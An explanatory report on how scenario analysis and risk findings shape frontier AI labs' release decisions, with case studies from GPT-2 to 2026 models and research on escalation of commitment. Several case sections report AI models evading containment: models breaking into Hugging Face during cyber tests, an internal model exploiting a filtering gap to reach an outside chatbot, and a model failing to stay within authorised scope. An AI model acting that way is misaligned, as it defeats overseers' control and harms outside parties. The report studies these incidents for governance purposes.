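# How safety scenario analysis influences frontier AI labs' release decisions

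## What scenario analysis is and how a model release is decided

Scenario analysis is a planning method in which a group works out in detail how a specific future could come about, then tests its plans against that future. Organisations use it mainly for long-term and emergency planning. Frontier AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models) use it to study harmful futures, such as a novice making a pathogen with a model's help or a model getting out of its test environment and onto the internet. They usually test a release plan against these scenarios. A release decision is the choice of whether to make a model available outside the company, and if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

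Most of these companies have tied that decision to a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve such documents. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine also contained a commitment to stop a deployment if a model develops the dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready. On paper, a scenario used in setting a threshold can therefore stop a launch, but it is harder to establish whether it does so once the leadership has picked a date.

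### The method and its neighbours

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries, chiefly finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and considers how an AI developer could use each against catastrophic risks. In scenario analysis, as the paper describes it, a company first picks a few driving forces, the events or trends that matter most, and combines their possible settings in every consistent way. Two forces with two settings each give four scenarios. The paper's example combines government energy policy (interventionist or hands-off) with natural gas development (favourable or unfavourable). Participants write a story for each scenario, identify the risks it would create or worsen, and then discuss strategies and emergency plans.

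The review also describes a version for emergencies, which is closer to what a lab needs when deciding on a release. Participants list worst cases, such as a leaked model, a model "escaping" into the internet, or a test showing that a model has high situational awareness (it knows much about its own circumstances, including that it is being tested). They work out what would follow from each and write a response plan.

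Koessler and Schuett recommend scenario analysis, giving it the middle of their three grades; the top grade goes to risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and collating expert forecasts. They advise developers to write several scenarios over different timeframes, from the next few months to several years, and to start with ordinary group discussion before paying for anything elaborate. They caution that there is little evidence that the scenarios people write come true, so nobody should treat them as predictions. They also note that the method gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. This second limitation looks more serious for a release decision, because the people who know most about a launch often want it to go ahead.

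Scenario analysis is easy to confuse with forecasting, capability testing and red-teaming, which developers do alongside it. Suppose a company plans to release, in eight weeks, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A forecaster would estimate the chance that criminals use it in a major attack within a year. A capability tester would give the model a set of real programs and count the flaws it finds and exploits. A red team, a group playing the attacker, would try to get past the model's refusals or break the security around it. A scenario analyst would write out a specific attack. For example, a thief buys a stolen corporate account on a Friday evening, uses the model to attack a firm that runs booking software for forty hospitals, and has broken into its systems by Saturday. The monitoring system raises an alert at two on Sunday morning. The analyst would then ask who reads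 the alert, whether that person can cut off a paying customer, and whether the launch plan puts anyone on shift that weekend.

A scenario is guesswork unless it draws on forecasts and test results. Koessler and Schuett left capability tests and red-teaming out of their review because they wanted general techniques from other industries, but they warn that these techniques are not enough on their own.

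Scenario work comes in several formats. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads people in assigned roles through an unfolding scenario. The facilitator introduces new information, called injects, such as a journalist's call or a bad test result, and the participants must decide how to respond. A pre-mortem needs no roles. A team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why.

### From the training run to general availability

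OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The detailed process has more steps, and they overlap.

Training comes first, and a company can review the risks before it begins. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in which 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should also do so before training. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not a public release follows. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, OpenAI employees can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

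The dangerous-capability tests come next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within its scope goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. It treats the capabilities found in any one round of testing as a lower bound on what users will eventually get the model to do.

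In safeguard tests, by contrast, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen in this particular deployment, attach safeguards to each, and measure whether the safeguards work. The result is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has begun to write what it calls safety cases, though The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company describing them as "an aspirational north star".

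The decision owner, the person with authority to move the launch date or stop the release, gives the sign-off. The company may then open the model to a limited group of testers or trusted customers, and later to everyone who accepts the ordinary terms (general availability). OpenAI considers this gradual expansion, with monitoring for abuse, a safeguard in itself.

Developers use scenarios early in this sequence, to choose what to test and to set thresholds, and again later, to rehearse a response. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, is based on a scenario in which a person with basic technical training sets out to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's tests follow that project through five phases (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release) and measure what help the model gives. A model reaches the "High" level when it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond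 what the tools of 2021 could offer. Google DeepMind uses a similar method, according to the passage that METR quotes. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

Many scenarios never lead to a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Under the Preparedness Framework, a convincing scenario about a harm that nobody can yet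 measure leads at most to research, not to a threshold.

Rehearsal has the least support in written policy. OpenAI keeps an incident response plan with procedures for triage, escalation and reporting, but the change log of the 2025 Preparedness Framework includes a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but drills are one of the few ways to find out in advance whether executives would act on that finding.

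Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks specifies when in the release process the launch date is set. The Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally, which suggests that the intention to release comes before the final tests. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI need not update a model's safety report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, so it evidently expects to know its release plans that far ahead. Companies probably settle on a firm date between the first capability results and sign-off, when sales staff, cloud partners and press officers all need one. This is an inference, and practice may well differ between companies and models.

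### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides on a release. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are company leaders from several functions, reads the test reports and makes a recommendation. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or other deployment conditions. The chief executive or a designee then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different course. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee risk under the Frontier Governance Framework.

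An exercise that convinces only the Safety Advisory Group has therefore changed a recommendation. The decision owner is the chief executive.

These rules date from April 2025 and still appear to be in force, but OpenAI has said it will revise them. It announced this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, after one of its models had attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and early tests had suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's highest cyber threshold. At the end of September, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The guidelines OpenAI published then covered one phase of training, not deployment. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version. In its November account of its three stages, OpenAI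 still includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, but it says more loosely that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

It is less clear who does the advising. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get access to model checkpoints, source code and researchers as each evaluation requires. Thezvi considers this less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so they bear on a public release only indirectly.

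At Anthropic, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who were to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. Anthropic has since moved to version 3, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to governance and review and has a section on a review that precedes internal deployment. Anyone planning an exercise there would need to check the policy in force at the time for who holds which powers. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) assigned approval to corporate governance bodies and named no single officer, so it is harder for outsiders to tell who makes the decision.

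### How a plan can change short of cancellation

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's advisers aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Outright cancellation is thus an unlikely recommendation, and a scenario exercise has more to gain from the changes that fall short of it:

- The company can set a later date. The delay can come well before the launch: Anthropic put off pre-training of its next model from November to January, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports.
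- It can narrow access, for instance to customers whose identity it has checked, with limits on how much they use the model and no option to retrain it.
- It can add safeguards. These cost money as well as time. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors.
- It can reduce what the model is able to do, by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data or by withholding tools such as internet access.
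- It can keep the model for internal use only. This is a weaker precaution than it sounds. Once a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity, large-scale internal use already calls for safeguards against the model itself, and at the "Critical" level the framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans.

A company can settle any of these in advance by writing down a tripwire, an observable result that obliges it to take a stated action. For example, a company might write, "If the model completes the simulated attack in more than one run in ten, only vetted customers get access for the first sixty days." A promise like "We will proceed with caution" is not a tripwire, because no result would show that the company had broken it.

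### What makes a leadership committed

A lab's leadership is committed to a release when it has announced a date, stated a strategy that the release serves, or spent money that it hopes the release will earn back. A public date is the easiest commitment to see, since customers and journalists can hold the company to it. A strategy can persist through bad news. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out the "Critical" cyber level for Astra, and closed with the aim of deploying such models "responsibly and broadly". Money already spent on a training run can't be recovered by any decision the company makes now, so it should not affect the decision, though future revenue should. In practice, people often respond to bad news about a chosen course by putting more into it when the news warrants putting in less. This tendency,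 called escalation of commitment, is strongest among those who chose the course.

Each of the three kinds of commitment makes a different change harder. A company that has announced a release date will resist a delay, but it can still launch on that date to a small group of vetted customers. A company whose strategy is broad access may accept a few weeks' delay more readily than a restricted launch. A company that has already spent money on the release will be most reluctant to limit the model to internal use, which brings in no customers. A facilitator who knows which commitment is involved can suggest the easier change to the decision owner, but only if the exercise includes more options than launching or not launching.

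## Releases that changed after a risk finding

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed release plans after learning something alarming about a model, and they did so several times in 2026. It is harder to show that the alarming finding caused the change. Companies postpone products for many reasons, and they choose which reason to publish. Five questions help to judge a case:

1. What plan stood before the finding? The best evidence is a launch date that became public before the company moved it.
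2. What did the company find, and when? A finding that came after the change can't have caused it.
3. What changed: the date, the customers with access, the safeguards, or only the wording of the announcement?
4. What did the change cost? If it cost nothing, the company may have wanted it anyway.
5. What else could explain it? Common candidates are a disappointing model, a rival's launch, a request from government and the hope of good publicity.

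A risk finding can be an imagined scenario, a measured test result or a real incident. A scenario exercise can produce only the first, so the cases that deserve the closest study are releases that changed because of a scenario alone.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent prose, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, though nobody had yet done any of this with GPT-2. OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August and the full one in November.

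OpenAI had never announced a launch date for GPT-2, so holding back the full model did not move one. But it broke with researchers' usual practice of publishing a model along with the paper describing it. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers, several of whom suspected a publicity stunt, but no revenue, since it had no product to sell. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, described little evidence of actual misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own replication of the full model.

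So a scenario alone can change a release. GPT-2 is poor evidence about committed leaders, though, because no customer was waiting for it and no investor was counting on income from it. The low level of misuse doesn't show whether the fear was sensible, because the scenarios may have been wrong or the nine months may have given people time to prepare.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

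Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. No earlier Anthropic model had triggered that level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators had found the model might help a novice build a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said of someone trying to make a dangerous virus that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. Before the launch, it added filters against weapons-related requests and tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

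In this case, a measured result triggered a rule that dated from September 2023, when Anthropic first published the policy. No outsider reported a delay to the launch. The visible burden is the work of building the filters and the computing power needed to run them, and the filters presumably irritate some biologists.

A safety threshold can constrain a release only if it is still in force at launch, and Anthropic had also changed its policy. In 2023 it promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It updated the policy about a week before the launch, and Obsolete found that the new version had only broad capability thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed warning signs originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

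Two months later, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, run and retrain on their own machines. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek version of a TechCrunch report, the release was due the following week when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed it indefinitely for further safety tests. He argued that the company could not recall the weights once it had published them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

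When OpenAI announced the delay, its concern was a scenario in which someone downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and trains the model for harm. It cited no test result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the researchers acted out this scenario by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" threshold, and OpenAI took the result as grounds for release. Some of this work may have been under way before the delay.

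Safety testing was probably a real reason for the second delay of OpenAI's open model, but concern about the model's quality may have been another. OpenAI had already delayed the model by a month in June, when Altman cited an unexpected and impressive research result. On the day of the second delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks. Aidan Clark, who led OpenAI's open-model team, said OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect.

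### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to a small set of partners, who would use it to defend software. In the system card, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic said it had not made the model generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". The main worry was the model's skill at finding security flaws. *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that by 28 May the company was claiming "swift progress" on safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

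The restriction followed a measurement and lasted about two months. Anthropic had not published a general release date, so nobody outside the company can say how long ordinary customers would have waited without the finding.

The restriction may not have been expensive, either. In Fortune in April, Nolan (2026) cited early estimates that Anthropic could charge participants about five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. The limited release also suited the corporate and security customers it was courting, though Anthropic had promised to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs. The cautious choice may well have been profitable too, so Mythos is weak evidence that a risk finding can overcome commercial pressure.

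### GPT-6 Astra, August 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case and the most complicated, because a real incident and a test result came within a month of each other. The incident, which did not involve Astra, was the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet during cybersecurity tests in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

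On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded from new evaluations and expert assessments that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI published the conclusion the next day. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

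OpenAI then stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" level and acknowledged that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

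OpenAI had gathered more evidence in those weeks. In one expert-led test, Astra built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. The safeguards had also improved. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than Sol on a test OpenAI had built from the Hugging Face incident.

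Most likely, the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause training, while the threshold finding put Astra under the strictest controls and narrowed its release. By 30 July, a week before the Astra finding, Altman was already saying that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Path to Astra* also places the two-week pause after the incident and says its purpose was to harden training systems. Yet on 18 August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Fortune adds that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the "Critical" level, which must have left the leadership less to decide.

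The original launch date remains unknown. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", so a release had been planned, but Axios could not establish the timing. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total cost.

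### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Swedish business paper Dagens PS reported the decision in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, citing the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which both gave safety as the reason. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. Reuters, summarising the Journal's report, said the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

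This case does well on most of the five questions. OpenAI had planned an October release, and a measured result came before the change. OpenAI set no new date. The timing was also commercially awkward, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier in response to Astra's success. However, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models on 20 September. If GPT-6.1 still needed work in late September, the pause may have made an October release impossible whatever the tests found.

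A real incident had caused that pause. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's account of OpenAI's report, describes an internal model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The model exploited a gap in the network filtering to ask an outside chatbot a question, which its task did not permit. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours.

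OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and a second safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

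Nobody has reported a customer launch that was delayed by the pause alone. The case is still useful to anyone planning an exercise because of the order of events. The incident stopped the work, and OpenAI then learned from a staged attack (an acted-out scenario) what it had to repair before restarting.

### Anthropic's two delays, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays that press reports often ran together.

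Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company did this "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and not because of any specific incident or concern (Associated Press, carried by WPXI). He said he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company. Mathur reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay did not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

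The other delay affected model launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. The classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson reports that the six-week delay applied to the public release, but the AP reports that it applied to pretraining. In the remarks Johnson quotes, Amodei does not name the paused models or give their original release dates.

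The hold on launches followed a measured result about a safeguard. No test result or incident prompted the November decision on pretraining. Its nearest trigger is an expectation Anthropic described when it launched Opus 5.5 in September. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic based its call for a slower pace largely on expecting that companies could soon train models able to automate AI research completely. This expectation may also explain the November decision, though that is an inference. If it does, a scenario would have changed the schedule of a company that had listed its shares eleven days earlier. It would also have changed when training started, before customers had a launch date.

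### Delays with other causes

Some well-known delays involved no risk finding. In 2024 Anthropic stopped giving a date for Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had promised for that year, and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* mentions no safety reason. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading labs were disappointed with their large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model performed well, but that Anthropic preferred to use it to improve a smaller model that was cheaper to run. A company in either position could easily have told the public it was taking extra time for safety.

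Governments can cause delays too. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains that, under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may give federal agencies confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A month's delay might therefore be due to a voluntary government review. That seems unlikely to fully explain Astra's delay, since the White House official described OpenAI as telling the government about a delay it had already planned.

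Accounts differ on why Meta delayed its Muse model in 2026, so the delay is not evidence for or against the influence of risk findings on releases. Any list of changed plans also leaves out the releases that went ahead despite warnings.

### Whether scenarios worked through old thresholds

One simple explanation for these changes would be that scenarios mostly influence releases years after they are written. A team imagines a harm and sets a threshold based on it, and the release changes when a model's measured abilities later cross that threshold. Astra fits this explanation well. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, 32 months before the measurement, and said in August 2026 that this was "well before" models had abilities at this level. Claude Opus 4 also fits, with about 20 months between Anthropic's first policy and the launch, although the policy changed in between and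 Anthropic never established that the model had crossed the threshold.

The other cases fit this pattern less well. OpenAI had no thresholds in 2019. In 2025, it delayed its open-weight model first, and a result below the threshold then cleared the model for release. Anthropic cited the size of the jump in capability to explain why it restricted Mythos Preview.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting exception. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do, not whether it stays within an authorised scope, so the relevant standard was probably much newer. In August OpenAI announced that it would now require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", and it named the Hugging Face incident as one of the reasons. If GPT-6.1 failed to meet that requirement, the incident led to a standard that stopped a launch, all in under three months and without a scenario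 from years before.

The hypothesis holds for two of the nine cases. A looser version seems to hold for four (Opus 4, Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's hold on launches). In these, the company apparently measured something against a standard it already had, whether years old or only weeks old, and the result changed the release.

Scenarios seem to have directly influenced two OpenAI releases, GPT-2 and the open-weight model. In both cases, OpenAI was about to publish weights that it could never take back. Two cases are not many, but the irreversibility may explain why scenarios mattered. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can respond to a worrying scenario by promising to monitor the model and shut it off if problems appear. It can't make that promise once other people have the weights. For an ordinary commercial launch, a scenario is probably more likely to affect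 the decision if it leads to a test with a passing threshold.

This count may understate the influence of scenario analysis on releases. A company that delays a launch has to explain why, and it will naturally cite a test or an incident. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI credits evaluations, expert assessments and the Hugging Face incident, and mentions no tabletop exercise or pre-mortem. If a planning session had changed Astra's schedule in the spring, before any announcement, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

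### Whether the delays cost anything

Sceptics doubt that the delays of 2026 were real sacrifices. Their best argument is that the original dates were less clear than in 2025, when OpenAI had planned the launch of its open-weight model to the week. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra comes from newspaper reports that appeared when OpenAI shelved it. Anthropic's November date for pretraining comes from the announcement that moved it to January, which Amodei made on the last day of November. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the work was running late anyway.

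Anthropic also kept releasing products. In its prospectus for investors, prepared before listing its shares, it ties revenue to new models and calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Wang and Soni (2026) report this in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* and note that Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions recent updates to the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic defends itself by saying that its call for pacing concerned future models that could automate AI research, not current ones. That is consistent, but it means the policy exempts the models that bring in revenue.

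Publicity is another possible motive for delaying a release. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the warnings from AI companies' staff might be "PR and marketing" ahead of stock market listings, according to Dagens PS. Her comment was about warnings, but the same suspicion applies to delays. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its own delay, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, observes that the news came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. One day's rise can't show why Anthropic delayed the release, since share prices move for many reasons, but it does make the delay hard to present as a pure loss for the company.

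The companies reply that the costs were real. OpenAI referred to "great cost" and Amodei to "costly delays". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up half its lead. But these statements come from interested parties and include no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or that circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

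The prospectus is better evidence, since a company can face legal liability for misleading investors. In it, Anthropic warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The warning is credible because the same article reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue, so holding back a launch would quickly reduce sales. The prospectus also describes regular judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

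This is limited evidence, because lawyers put anything that might go wrong into a prospectus, and "could slow" is not an admission that a particular delay lost a particular sum. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry does not join. If he is right, the November delay went somewhat further than investors had reason to expect, because Anthropic announced it on its own.

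The publicity argument is also weaker for OpenAI. Altman had called a 2026 listing "ill-advised", so the company had no imminent share sale to promote, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the week after its main rival launched. The delays probably did both companies some harm. The evidence for this is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra and weakest for Mythos Preview, and outsiders can't measure the harm in either case.

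### The cases compared

| Case | Plan known beforehand | Main trigger | What changed | Cost to the company | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | No date; publication was the custom | Scenario | Release in stages over nine months | Some goodwill, no revenue | Publicity |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | No date known to have moved | Test result | Stronger safeguards at launch | Building and running filters | Reputation |
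| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | Launch due the next week | Scenario, then tests | About three weeks' delay | Lost time against open rivals | Model quality; Kimi K2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | None public | Test result | Partners only for about two months | Unclear; up to $100 million in subsidised use | Higher prices from fewer customers |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A plan existed, date unknown | Test result for the release, incident for the training pause | Release 27 days after the warning, with restricted cyber access | "Great cost", no figure | Work running late |
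| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | October, from newspaper reports | Test result | Shelved with no new date | Ground lost to Opus 5.5 | Effects of the September pause |
| OpenAI's September pause (2026) | Training in progress | Incident | 11 days without frontier training | Research time | None obvious |
| Anthropic's pretraining (2026) | November, known only from the delay | Neither test nor incident; perhaps a scenario | At least six weeks' delay | Part of its lead | Work running late; publicity |
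| Anthropic's hold on launches (2026) | Some launches planned, dates unknown | Test result on safeguards | General releases paused | "Costly", no figure | Publicity |

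## Why committed leaders discount warnings

A warning can fail to affect a launch decision for several reasons. The leader who chose the plan may find the warning less credible than an outsider would. Staff may never pass it on. A team may have seen the same warning sign so often that its members no longer take it seriously. And people in a meeting may demand proof from the person who gives the warning instead of from those who want to launch. The evidence comes from experiments with students, interviews with employees and the inquiries into two space shuttle accidents, not from AI companies.

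### Escalation of commitment

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment on escalation. Staw had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company with two divisions. About half chose which division would get $10 million for research and development. The others learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then showed the students five years of invented results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

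Students who had made the first choice and saw it fail put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, into the failing division. Those whose choice had succeeded put in 46%, or about $9 million. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice. Staw attributed the effect to self-justification, in which people who caused a failure keep investing to show that they were right. A rival explanation, based on prospect theory's account of how people weigh gains and losses, is that the person who made the choice sees the bad results as a loss and takes bigger risks to escape it.

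The effect has proved hard to reproduce. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, used Staw's case materials but changed the subject to advertising and product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, the average share reinvested was 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) ran Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into successful projects, and it made no difference who had made the first decision. The study left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, and this omission may have weakened participants' sense of ownership. Preregistered replications are harder to dismiss because their designers commit to the analysis in advance. One, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation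 of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of 35 years of this research. It found that personal responsibility increased escalation on average, despite the failed replications. Money and time already spent, a threat to the decision-maker's self-image, and closeness to completion also increased it. People who expected to regret carrying on escalated less. Closeness to completion matters for a release because the most informative safety tests come when the model is nearly finished.

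Staw measured how much money people committed. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) instead examines how people treat warnings. In its third experiment, 164 students learned that a division was failing, then chose four expert reports to read from a set of eight, four favouring more funding and four opposing it. They rated each report they read for credibility, relevance and its author's expertise. Twenty other people, who had no decision to make, had already rated the same reports, which provided a neutral baseline.

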